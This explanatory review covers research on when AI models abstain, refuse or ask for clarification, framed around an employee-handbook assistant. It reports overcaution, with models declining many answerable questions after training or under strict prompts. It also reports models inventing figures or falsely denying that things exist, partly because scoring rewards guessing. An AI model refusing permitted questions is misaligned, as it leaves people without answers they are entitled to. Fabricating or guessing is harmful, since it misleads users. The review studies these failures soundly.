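How much risk is too much depends on the cost of a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer scores +1, a wrong one −*L*, and abstaining 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering scores on average

$$p - L(1-p)$$

This is above zero only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Cost of a wrong answer (*L*) | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
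| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Many benchmarks score answers as in the first row, giving zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this teaches models to guess. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40, and the other guesses and gets 10 of them right. The guesser scores 70 and the abstainer 60, but if each wrong answer lost 3 points (*L* = 3), the guesser would score −20 and the abstainer would still score 60. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the test instructions, so that a model can adjust how sure it needs to be before answering.

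The argument shows that guessing raises a model's score under such marking, but not how much of the guessing in current models comes from that marking. Pham and colleagues' training results are consistent with the argument, since a model that got no credit for declining almost stopped declining.

The score of 0 for abstaining is also an assumption. If a refusal means the employee has to call the personnel office, and that call lowers the score by *C*, the threshold drops to (*L* − *C*)/(1 + *L*). With *L* = 3 and *C* = 0.4, the assistant should answer if its chance of being right is above 65%.

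The harder problem is getting the good estimate of *p* that the rule needs. The small models in Setiawan's study were very confident on questions they mostly got wrong, so their confidence would exceed the 75% threshold nearly every time.

### Refusing for the right reason

Documents can fail to answer a question in several ways. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, started with questions that leading models could answer and had language models introduce a defect into the question or the documents. They kept an altered version only if every model in a checking panel approved it. There are six kinds of defect, shown here with examples adapted to the handbook:

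| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A rule refers to "the manager", but the employee has two |
| Contradiction | One page gives 25 days of leave and another gives 28 |
| Missing information | The section on parental leave has no figure |
| False premise | The employee asks how long the sabbatical is, but the handbook says there isn't one |
| Wrong level of detail | The employee asks for the average salary, but the handbook gives only two people's pay |
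| Not a factual question | The employee asks whether the leave policy is fair |

Each defect comes in three intensities. At the lowest, a competent reader can resolve the problem, so the model should answer. At the other two, the model should refuse and choose the code that matches the reason for refusing. A refusal with the wrong code counts as a failure.

Claude Sonnet 4 had the best refusal accuracy on questions with a single document, at 73.0%, but dropped to 36.1% on questions with several documents. DeepSeek-R1 had the best refusal accuracy on those, at 47.4%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages probably don't apply to current models.

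The scores count a refusal only if the model gives the right reason, so they understate how often the models declined. When the models gave the wrong reason, it was often "missing information", which they used as a catch-all. A refusal with the wrong reason still protects the employee from a wrong answer, but it may send them looking in the wrong place. If the assistant says the handbook has no leave figure when it has two conflicting ones, nobody will correct the handbook.

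The refusal rate isn't enough by itself, because a model may also refuse questions it should answer. On single documents, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it refused over 60% of the questions it should have answered. The models that missed fewer necessary refusals tended to make more unnecessary ones (a correlation of −0.78).

Muhamed and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were. The models reported maximum confidence in more than 73% of replies, although their accuracy was only 40% to 69%. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for up to 4,096 tokens before answering improved its refusal accuracy by less than a percentage point. Training made more difference. Among the open OLMo-2 models, versions trained on preferences between pairs of answers refused correctly more often than versions trained only to imitate examples, and 3.4 times as often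 at one size.

### Questions about things added later

RefusalBench creates its defects artificially, whereas *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) uses gaps that arise when documents fall out of date. Its documents are 2,642 pages of the wiki for the video game Minecraft, as they stood on 31 March 2025. The 300 unanswerable questions concern things the wiki documented only later, and another 700 questions have answers in these pages. Unlike a handbook assistant, the models may also use their parametric knowledge, so a question counts as unanswerable only if neither source is expected to contain the answer.

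One question was how many armor points a horse gets from copper horse armor. The correct answer is 4, but the older pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context didn't contain the answer and that it would need to know whether copper horse armor exists. Llama 3.3 70B, with no documents, invented a figure of 8 points. Qwen3 32B said that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and so gives 0 points, then gave the figure for golden armor.

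Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models, 13 of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 40 configurations. Each ran with no retrieval, with one search that returned five passages, and with repeated retrieval, in which the model could request up to two more rounds if it judged the passages insufficient. The averages were:

| | No retrieval | One retrieval | Repeated retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
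| Unanswerable: correctly abstained | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: denied the premise | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Answerable: attempted | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

The first search helped on both kinds of question. Passages about four other kinds of horse armor seem to make it clear that the answer is missing, whereas a model with no documents just produces a likely number. The extra rounds of search reduced correct abstention by 10 points and raised accuracy by less than a point.

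For example, GPT-OSS 120B was asked about the types of "Sulfur Cube", a creature added after the cut-off. With no documents, it invented three types. After one search, it correctly abstained. After further searches, it found a page on the Magma Cube, treated it as the same creature, and described that instead. Similarly, a handbook assistant that kept searching for "sabbatical" might find the rules for "unpaid leave" and present them as the sabbatical policy.

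Repeated searching also gives the model more text, which may itself make the model less likely to abstain. In a test on 11 models, retrieving ten passages instead of five lowered correct abstention from 56.8% to 51.7%. In a test on 12 models, rewriting the query and reranking the results lowered it from 54.7% to 49.8%, while accuracy rose by about a point. Correct abstention fell in all 12, though for most the drop was too small to be statistically significant. It may have fallen because better retrieval finds passages that look more like an answer, even when there isn't one.

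The wording of the question also affected how often models correctly abstained. Each question opens with a short scenario, such as riding a horse across the plains. When Thakur and colleagues removed the scenarios, correct abstention rose from 50.9% to 57.4% across ten models. Employees also tend to explain their situation before asking a question, so tests with bare questions may overstate how often an assistant will correctly decline to answer.

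### Denying that the thing exists

Qwen3 32B's reply about copper horse armor is an example of premise denial. Thakur and colleagues count such a denial as a failure even if it happens to be true, because the model had no basis for it. The wiki pages could show only that the item wasn't documented by March 2025. An employee who reads "The handbook does not cover sabbaticals" knows to ask the personnel office, but one who reads "The company does not offer sabbaticals" has no reason to.

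If a document's wording indicates that a list is complete, the assistant can answer "no" when asked about something that isn't on it. For example, if the handbook reads "The company offers only the following kinds of leave" and sabbaticals aren't listed, the assistant can say that the company doesn't offer them.

Reasoning made premise denial more common. Users could switch reasoning on and off in thirteen models, which allows a controlled comparison that Vectara's leaderboard lacks. Without retrieval, reasoning lowered correct abstention by an average of 14 points. The drop was significant for eight models, and none improved significantly. Just over half of the lost abstentions became premise denials, and the rest became attempted answers. Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) had also tested models without retrieval, on a collection of unanswerable questions called AbstentionBench, and found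 that training for reasoning lowered abstention.

With one retrieval, turning reasoning on lowered the rate of correct abstention by only 0.9 points on average, because opposite effects nearly cancelled out. The rate rose by 11.6 points for the six Qwen3 models and fell by 11.6 points for the other seven. It therefore isn't safe to assume that a reasoning mode will make a handbook assistant either more or less likely to decline when the handbook doesn't hold the answer.

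Under a more lenient rule that counts premise denials as abstentions, the results on retrieval hold, but those on reasoning and release date change. The strict rule seems right for a handbook, since an unfounded "no" can mislead an employee as much as an unfounded "yes". But Thakur and colleagues didn't tell the models that the game might contain newer items, and haven't tested whether doing so would help. An operator can easily add a line such as "The handbook does not list everything the company offers."

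Bigger and newer models were not clearly better at abstaining. Among the 20 open-weight models, size correlated with accuracy (0.60) but not significantly with correct abstention (−0.24). Across all 27 models, release date did not correlate significantly with correct abstention either (−0.16). With 20 models, only a correlation of about 0.45 or more would be significant, so a weaker link with size could exist. Individual models differed greatly. With one retrieval and reasoning off, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly abstained on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions, while the newer Qwen3.5 27B did so on 36.0%.

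The study covers one game and doesn't include the largest commercial models. The closest models it includes are small or fast versions, such as GPT-5 mini (70.3%) and Gemini 3 Flash (71.3%).

### When a search makes matters worse

Retrieval roughly tripled correct abstention in DeclineCraft, but Joren and colleagues found that it made Gemini 1.5 Pro abstain less often, on 18.6% of questions instead of all of them. Much of that drop was an improvement, because the figures include questions that retrieval had made answerable.

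In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by counting answerable and unanswerable questions separately. They tested nine models with and without a search tool on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered abstention on the other half by about 7 points. Much of that decline came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%.

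The two studies probably disagree because they used different kinds of unanswerable questions. Xie and colleagues used questions like "How many eggs do tigers lay?" and one about who won the 2030 World Cup. A model can recognize the problem with these before it searches, so the search results can only distract it. A question about copper horse armor looks answerable, so the model has to check the documents to find that the answer is missing. Most questions to a handbook assistant are of this second kind. The models abstained least on Xie and colleagues' underspecified questions, but for many of those, asking the user what they meant would be better than abstaining.

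Xie and colleagues found that six models abstained only 16% to 20% of the time when all the retrieved documents seemed to support an answer, and 89% to 99% of the time when all of them indicated that the question had none. But only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer, since people rarely write down what isn't known.

An employer can address a gap in its handbook by stating it, for example with the line "The company has no sabbatical policy; ask the personnel office about unpaid leave." The assistant can then quote that line if the search finds it. When Xie and colleagues added ten such documents for each question to their collection, abstention rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the new documents ranked too low in the search results.

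Changing the prompt had a larger effect. Telling the models that abstaining was acceptable raised abstention from 50.2% to 60.2%, and including examples of good refusals raised it to 63.4%. Accuracy on the answerable questions fell by less than two points in both cases, which seems a good trade for such an easy change.

### Declining too often

A model that refuses everything would have a perfect abstention score, so a test also has to measure over-abstention. *LIT-RAGBench*, by Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), does this with invented companies and products, which rules out answers from memory. It tells the model to answer from the context and to say so if the evidence is missing. These are averages over its Japanese and English versions:

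| Model | Abstained when it should | Declined although the answer was there |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.9% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 6.5% |
| o3 | 82.5% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.7% | 21.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 abstained most reliably when the documents lacked the answer, but it also declined a quarter of the questions it could have answered. GPT-5 abstained almost as reliably and made far fewer unnecessary refusals. Llama-3.1-8B did badly on both measures, so caution alone doesn't explain its refusals. Itai and colleagues suggest that weaker models decline when they can't work out the answer from the passages.

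Each version has only 54 answerable questions, so one question changes a rate by nearly two percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 8 of them in Japanese and 20 in the English translation, which suggests that its refusals depended on the language as well as the evidence. Models also often declined when a long table was split across passages that arrived in random order, even though all the data was there. A handbook with a long table of leave entitlements by grade and length of service could cause the same problem.

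A strict instruction has a similar effect. Thakur and colleagues gave models some of their Minecraft questions, each with one passage, and used RefusalBench's prompt, which restricts the model to the context. Several open-weight models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. Declining an answerable question was often correct under this prompt rather than over-abstention, because the passage was the one containing the target fact for only 46% of those questions.

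### Training models to abstain

Instead of relying on prompts, Trust-Align trains models to prefer answers based on the documents, and refusals when the documents lack the answer. Thakur and colleagues tested a version with 3 billion parameters on DeclineCraft. Its correct abstention rate was 89.3%, compared with 35.7% for the model it was trained from, Qwen2.5-3B. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 49.1% to 22.7%.

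Training mostly made the model decline more often. The answers it still gave were right 52.2% of the time, compared with 50.3% before training, and that figure should have risen much more if the model had learned to decline the questions it would get wrong. The comparison is a little unfair because Trust-Align teaches a model to rely on documents alone, while DeclineCraft also accepts answers from memory. But the search found the right passage for 91% of the answerable questions, so this difference can't explain most of the refusals.

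The threshold rule shows when such a trade is worthwhile. Out of 100 questions in DeclineCraft's mix, with partly correct answers counted as half right, the results and scores come to roughly:

| | Right | Wrong | Score, *L* = 0 | Score, *L* = 1 | Score, *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 34 | 53 | 34 | −19 | −125 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 16 | 18 | 16 | −2 | −38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53 | 22 | 53 | 31 | −13 |
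| Declining everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Trust-Align does better than the untrained model once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half the credit for a right one. When the penalty reaches about nine-tenths of the credit, declining every question does better than using either model. Gemini 3 Flash, a far more capable model without this training, does better than declining every question until the penalty reaches about 2.4 times the credit. An operator who can choose seems to gain more from a more capable model than from a more cautious one.

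A third model, Abstain-R1 3B, learned through reinforcement learning to say "I don't know" and explain what is missing. It abstained on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 73.1% of the answerable ones. Given the same prompt template but without this training, Qwen2.5-3B abstained on 75.7% and attempted 75.9%, so the prompt accounts for much of the improvement. Thakur and colleagues conclude that training shifted all three specially trained models (they also tested a larger Trust-Align version) along the existing trade-off between answering and abstaining without improving the trade-off itself.

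Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, try to improve both at once. They retrieve passages for each training question and ensure that only half of the cases include the passage with the answer. The model must either quote its evidence and answer, or state that the evidence is insufficient. It earns a reward of 0.5 for a correctly formatted reply and 1 more for choosing correctly between the two. If it was right to answer, it earns more for the quality of the quote and the answer.

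This reward still favors answering. Let *p* be the chance that the evidence is sufficient and *c* the average reward for quality. Answering then earns 0.5 + *p*(1 + *c*), and declaring the evidence insufficient earns 0.5 + (1 − *p*). Answering is the better choice if

$$p > \frac{1}{2 + c}$$

If *c* were 1, the model should answer whenever the evidence had a better than one-in-three chance of being sufficient. That threshold is much lower than the 75% for a question where mistakes are serious, but it still rewards declining.

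Zhao and colleagues trained two small models on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, and HotpotQA. The results on test questions from the same two sets, before and after training, were:

| Model and questions | Answerable: right | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, QASPER | 78.8% → 74.3% | 42.2% → 74.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 89.5% → 91.6% | 60.8% → 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, QASPER | 70.6% → 70.1% | 30.7% → 74.5% |
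| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 27.4% → 88.9% | 89.2% → 44.6% |

On HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B improved at both declining unanswerable questions and answering the rest correctly. On QASPER, both models became much better at declining and lost little or no accuracy. Trust-Align did far worse in the same tests. With it, Qwen3-4B declined 96.6% of the unanswerable HotpotQA questions but got only 11.5% of the answerable ones right. The last row is less encouraging because an overcautious model ended up answering more than half of the questions it should have declined, though the average of the two columns still rose from 58% to 67%.

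GRACE therefore seems to escape the trade-off to some extent, at least for small models and the kinds of questions it was trained on. Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment only once. They also count a reply as declining if it warns that the evidence is insufficient but then guesses from memory. An employer with a strict handbook assistant would have to forbid such guesses. Their method of building training data would suit a handbook well, though. An employer can take a question the handbook answers and remove the passages that answer it, which creates a second training example where the assistant should decline.

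## Does a model notice that a question is ambiguous, and does it say so?

An assistant should notice when a question such as "How much leave do I get?" has more than one meaning, and address the ambiguity in its reply. Researchers test these abilities separately because a model could notice the ambiguity without addressing it.

### Kinds of ambiguity

Su and Cardie sort ambiguous questions into six kinds, plus a category for everything else:

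| Kind | Example | What the question leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time | "Who was the president?" | The year |
| Identity | "Who is Ben Stone?" | Which of several characters with that name |
| Version | "Who played Annie?" | The 1982, 1999 or 2014 version |
| Scope | "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" | A continent, a front or a single battle |
| Wording | "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" | A literal translation or the cultural symbol |
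| Place | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" | The US or the UK |

These kinds of ambiguity overlap. "Who was the president?" omits the country as well as the year. The leave question is probably ambiguous in scope, since "leave" covers several entitlements and the employee hasn't said which.

*Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) adds questions that depend on an unstated standard, such as a request for the "best" smartwatches of 2023. These questions have no fixed list of interpretations, so they are hard to include in a test that compares replies with a list of correct answers.

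Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, distinguish ambiguity that anyone can see from ambiguity that a reader needs some knowledge to see. The search query "what is the" is visibly incomplete, but "What is the capital of Georgia?" looks fine to a reader who has heard of only one Georgia. The leave question is also of the second type.

### How AmbigQA labels its questions

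Most of the evidence comes from AmbigQA and therefore depends on its labels. Min and colleagues gave crowdworkers 14,042 Google queries and a search box limited to English Wikipedia. The workers looked for every plausible answer to each query. If they found more than one, they edited the question slightly for each answer, so that the edited question had only that answer. For example, they split a question about the season in which Meredith and Derek get married in *Grey's Anatomy* into one about their informal wedding (season 5) and one about their legal wedding (season 7).

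For each development and test question, two workers searched for answers independently, and a third checked and combined their answers unless they already matched exactly. Only one worker searched for answers to each training question, and nobody checked the result. Workers found 47% of the training questions ambiguous, 51% of the development questions and 56% of the test questions. Min and colleagues attribute the lower training figure to a single worker missing some answers. A question labeled "unambiguous" may therefore have a second answer that nobody found.

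Some of the "ambiguous" labels are also disputable. Workers answered "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" with a peak, a state and a country, which all describe the same spot. Lee and colleagues call a question ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under one reading. By that rule, 206 AmbigQA questions that earlier work had flagged as ambiguous are clear. Answering such a question directly isn't a mistake, even if a test counts it as a failure.

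### Underspecified questions in ordinary tests

Question sets not designed to be ambiguous also contain underspecified questions. Huang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3-4B, to classify 3,824 questions from four widely used sets. It flagged as underspecified 15.9% of the questions in TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and 53.4% of those in FRAMES, whose questions take several steps to answer. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answering without documents, did significantly worse on the flagged questions. When asked "Who is the richest club in the championship?", GPT-4o named Leicester City, but the reference answer was Manchester City. The question doesn't specify the championship, the year or the meaning of "richest".

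Huang and colleagues then had one of the two models rewrite the flagged questions to remove the gaps, and the other answer the new versions. These are the F1 scores before and after:

| Question set | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0% → 57.3% | 38.8% → 50.0% |
| HotpotQA | 34.6% → 51.8% | 41.2% → 50.6% |
| TriviaQA | 75.8% → 83.6% | 76.0% → 74.4% |
| FRAMES | 24.4% → 41.6% | 37.1% → 46.5% |

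Rewriting the questions raised seven of the eight scores, most of them by 9 to 20 points. But the rewriter saw the reference answer and could add details that pointed towards that answer, so Huang and colleagues describe the gains as an upper bound. They checked that the new questions shared few words with the answers, which rules out simple copying but not clues. Rewriting some clear questions in the same way would show how much of the gain comes from such clues.

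The percentages of underspecified questions are also rough. The classifier was right on 77% of 150 expert-checked questions and 71% of a larger set. If it wrongly flagged 15% of clear questions, it would flag 15% of a dataset that had no underspecified questions, which is roughly the figure for TriviaQA. It flagged one FRAMES question because the cause of death of Franz Liszt's father is contested, even though the question has only one meaning.

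### Asked to answer, and asked to judge

Su and Cardie compared whether models recognize ambiguity with how they respond to it, using the same questions for both. They drew 1,000 questions at random from AmbigQA, 575 ambiguous and 425 clear, and tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen family. In one test, the models answered the questions, and a judge model, GPT-5 nano, recorded whether each response contained a refusal, a clarifying question or an answer. In the other, the models labeled each question "ambiguous" or "unambiguous". Su and Cardie ran both tests with and without the Wikipedia passages that come with each question.

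When asked whether questions were ambiguous, eight of the ten models correctly labeled 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer, the models typically answered more than 95% of all questions, and none asked for clarification in more than 5.4% of cases. Su and Cardie call this "knowing but not showing".

High accuracy on ambiguous questions doesn't prove that a model recognizes them, however. A program that labeled everything "ambiguous" would get 100%. The table therefore also shows how often six of the models called a clear question ambiguous. All figures are for questions without passages:

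| Model | Hits: ambiguous questions labeled ambiguous | False alarms: clear questions labeled ambiguous | Difference | Ambiguous questions on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 23.7 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 18.4 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 9.1 | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 24.4 | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 7.1 | 4.9% |
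| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.5 | 1.9% |

The difference between hits (ambiguous questions labeled ambiguous) and false alarms (clear questions labeled ambiguous) measures recognition better than hits alone. Qwen2.5-14B labeled about 70% of both kinds of question ambiguous, so its 69.7% hit rate almost entirely reflects a bias toward that label. With this many questions, a difference of less than about 6 points could be chance, and the differences for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen2.5-7B are also that small. GPT-4 had the opposite bias and labeled nearly every question clear. Across all ten models, hits averaged 62% and false alarms 49%.

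The judging prompt may have encouraged false alarms. Its definition of ambiguous questions included those that "could refer to different entities, time periods, or contexts", and almost any question can be read that way. Some false alarms may also be real ambiguities that AmbigQA's workers missed. But GPT-4.1 also labeled 52% of the edited questions ambiguous, even though people had written those to have one answer. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) describes another source of false alarms, in which models sometimes report a nonexistent ambiguity to explain why their guesses at an answer differ.

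The ten models were worse at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones than the 60–80% suggests, but the better ones could do it to some extent. GPT-4.1 flagged ambiguous questions 24 percentage points more often than clear ones, yet it asked for clarification on only 0.3% of the ambiguous ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, but it did so on 5.4% of the clear questions and 4.9% of the ambiguous ones, so it doesn't seem to have asked because it noticed ambiguity.

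The evidence that models don't show they noticed the ambiguity also has weaknesses. The judge model had no category for a reply that states its assumption or covers several readings. "25 days of annual leave and 16 weeks of parental leave" would count as a direct answer, although it shows that the model noticed both readings. The judge's labels were also inconsistent. For GPT-4.1 on ambiguous questions without passages, it labeled 99.5% of replies as containing an answer and almost none as containing a refusal or clarifying question, but it labeled only 91.7% as containing an answer and nothing else. Even if all the remaining replies were clarifying questions, GPT-4.1 would have asked for clarification less than a tenth of the time.

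The models were told to answer, which discourages them from asking for clarification. Su and Cardie also list results for runs under a setting called "refuse if ambiguous", but don't describe its wording. Without passages, GPT-4.1 got 52.0% of the ambiguous questions right under this setting and 53.2% in the ordinary runs. If the setting did tell the model to refuse, the model must still have answered most of the questions it would have labeled ambiguous, or its accuracy would have fallen sharply.

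Asking for clarification wouldn't have corrected every wrong answer. GPT-4.1 answered only 55.0% of the edited questions correctly without passages, so it often lacked the fact even when the meaning was clear. A handbook assistant is in a better position because the only thing it lacks is which leave figure the employee wants.

### What the documents change

Supplying passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on the clear questions and from 46% to 55% on the ambiguous ones. It also reduced how often models asked for clarification on the ambiguous questions, from 1.2% to 0.4% on average.

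Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the presence of passages as a sign that the question is answerable, and don't use the passages to look for other readings. Their results on judging ambiguity only partly fit this explanation. With the passages, the average share of ambiguous questions that models judged ambiguous fell from 62% to 59%, while the share of unambiguous questions they judged ambiguous fell from 49% to 38%. If the passages had only made models more likely to answer "unambiguous", the two rates should have fallen by similar amounts. The gap between them grew for nine of the ten models, so the passages helped models tell the two kinds of question apart, even though they asked for clarification less often.

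That combination is a problem for an assistant built around documents. The handbook shows that "leave" has two readings, but supplying it seems to make the model less likely to mention them.

### Signals inside the model

Researchers can look for signs that a model recognizes ambiguity by asking it to judge a question. They can also check whether its hidden states differ between ambiguous and unambiguous questions before it starts to write. They do this with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the hidden states.

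In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained probes on three small models. The probes distinguished AmbigQA's ambiguous questions from their edited versions with 91% to 95% accuracy. Changing the activity of one to three neurons (single numbers in the hidden state) made the models abstain or ask for clarification on 13% to 52% of the ambiguous questions they had previously answered.

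The second result shows that these numbers affect behavior, but the first may partly reflect wording. The clear questions were edits of the ambiguous ones, usually with words added, so a probe could do well by detecting the added detail. For example, "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" became "Who won MVP at the NBA All-Star game in 2018?" Zhang and colleagues also took probes that read only those few neurons and tested them on 1,000 quiz questions from TriviaQA, most of them clear. The probes classified 89% to 98% of the questions correctly. But quiz questions are detailed too, so the probes could still have been detecting detail.

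*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) gives cleaner evidence about a related failure. Models often reply with a number to questions that formal rules make impossible to answer, such as the value of cot(−540°), which is undefined. Du and Hu looked for a single direction in the hidden state (one weighted sum of its numbers) that separates impossible questions in mathematics and programming from answerable ones. In 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, such a direction scored 0.939 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

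Du and Hu then compared this direction with the one that earlier work had linked to refusing harmful requests. The two were almost unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.087 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap). They conclude that the models detect the impossibility, but that the signal doesn't reach the refusal mechanism learned in training. When they pushed Mistral-7B's hidden state along the first direction, the model treated answerable questions as invalid 33 to 35 percentage points more often than when they pushed it in a random direction.

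Du and Hu limit this conclusion to impossible questions. They had much less success steering models on questions whose answer was missing from a passage, and they didn't test ambiguous ones. The leave question also differs from one about an undefined cotangent because it has two good answers.

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested whether acting on a model's internal signal of missing information would help. In six newer open models, probes detected missing information in mathematics problems and in passages. They did so even when the same question appeared with both a sufficient and an insufficient passage, so they could not have relied on the question's wording. In conversations where the user revealed a task's details one at a time, a probe could also tell when details were still missing, but a classifier that used only the words of the user's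 messages did equally well.

Kamiński and colleagues then used the probe to make four of the models ask a clarifying question whenever it detected a gap. The probe was right 74% to 88% of the time, compared with 54% to 58% for asking at random. The models still didn't reliably complete more tasks than they did without the probe. Kamiński and colleagues attribute most of the remaining shortfall to how the models used the replies.

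### Newer models

Su and Cardie's ten models date from 2025 or earlier. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 1,142 ambiguous AmbigQA questions. Each model talked with a simulated user who had one particular reading in mind and would explain it if the model asked or guessed wrong. Nothing in the prompt indicated that the questions were ambiguous.

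Both models usually tried to answer at once, and GPT-5.4 made 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation and Claude Opus 4.6 made 0.88. GPT-5.4 got through 31.8% of its conversations without a wrong assumption or a needless question, and Claude Opus 4.6 got through 30.5%. On this measure, the newer models did about as well as a model that never asks and always chooses the same reading of a given question. Such a model would start correctly in at most 31.3% of the 3,649 conversations, because each question appeared once for every reading. Dutta and colleagues also count a reply that covers several readings as a set of assumptions, so such replies get no credit in this test either.

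Prompts that mention ambiguity have mixed effects. Asking GPT-5.4 to first consider whether it needed a follow-up question did not reduce its wrong assumptions, which stayed at 0.85 per conversation. Telling it to ask when it detected ambiguity cut them to 0.28, but it then repeated its questions 1.83 times per conversation instead of 0.12 and asked many more irrelevant ones. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) similarly found that models told to clarify either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing detail.

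Models can also fail to say that a question is unanswerable. In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), GPT-6 Sol chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for only 8.6% of the multiple-choice medical questions where that was correct, although it got 94.6% of the answerable ones right. Its prompt didn't mention that some questions might be unanswerable. The much older GPT-4o chose that option 3.7% of the time without a warning and 44% to 52% of the time with one.

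### Why models don't ask

The prompt is the best-tested explanation for this silence. The results for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 show that models stay silent partly because nobody has told them they may ask or abstain. But GPT-5.4's repeated questions suggest that permission to ask doesn't give a model good judgment about when to ask.

The idea that documents act as a cue has been only partly tested. Su and Cardie ran the same questions with and without passages, so it is fairly clear that passages make models ask for clarification less often, but less clear why. The passages may simply give the model something to answer with, or cover one reading better than the others. Adding irrelevant passages of the same length would help separate these explanations. If models then asked less often by the same amount, the mere presence of documents would explain the drop.

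Su and Cardie's main explanation is that developers train models to produce replies that people rate as helpful, and a complete answer looks more helpful than a question. They don't test this, since they neither trained a model nor compared versions of one before and after such training. *STaR-GATE* (2024) cites a 2023 study by Shaikh and colleagues which found a correlation, in early models, between this kind of training and fewer attempts to ask follow-up questions.

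Du and Hu compared six pairs of models on impossible questions, before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The signal for impossibility was nearly unrelated to the direction for harmful requests both before and after this training. At least for these questions, training seems to have failed to connect recognizing an impossible question with refusing to answer it, rather than to have broken an existing connection.

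A related explanation is that raters usually see only one turn. Suppose that 60 of 100 employees who ask about leave mean annual leave. A rater comparing "You get 25 days" with "Do you mean annual leave or parental leave?" sees that only the first reply gives an answer. Raters who also saw the next turn would see that the direct answer satisfied 60 employees, while the question satisfied all 100 but required an extra message.

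*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) bases a training method on this explanation. The method simulates the next turn of the conversation before raters choose a response, and breaks ties in favor of the direct answer so that the model doesn't learn to ask unnecessary questions. Because it changes what the raters see, it tests the explanation more directly than comparing finished models does.

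## What does a model assume when details are missing, and what does that cost?

A model usually doesn't work out the inferred intent of "How much leave do I get?" in a separate step. Once the reply begins "You get", the next token is either "25" or "16", and that choice settles the reading. In idealized form, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *q* with passages *D* is

$$p(y \mid q, D) = \sum_z p(z \mid q, D)\; p(y \mid q, z, D)$$

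where *z* runs over the possible readings. The first factor is the probability of a reading given everything in the context, and the second is the probability of the answer under that reading. Suppose annual leave comes out at 60% and parental leave at 40%. If the software always takes the likeliest token, the reply will be "25 days" every time. A modest lean towards one reading becomes a fixed policy, and nobody who means parental leave gets the right figure.

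A model may lean toward reading "leave" as annual leave if the word mostly meant that in its training text. The conversation can also favor one reading. An employee who wrote "I'm due in March" two messages earlier has nearly said which kind of leave they mean, and asking would be a nuisance. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone for its owner, counts it as a failure either to assume something without support or to ask for a detail that the owner's activity history already contains. The seven agents tested had particular trouble with details that only the owner could supply.

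One question can require several such choices. Dutta and colleagues count the decisions needed to reach a single answer. In their example, "seniority" can mean age, rank or joining date. With those three meanings of "senior" and two of "leave", the question "How much leave do senior staff get?" would have six possible readings.

### When the search settles the meaning

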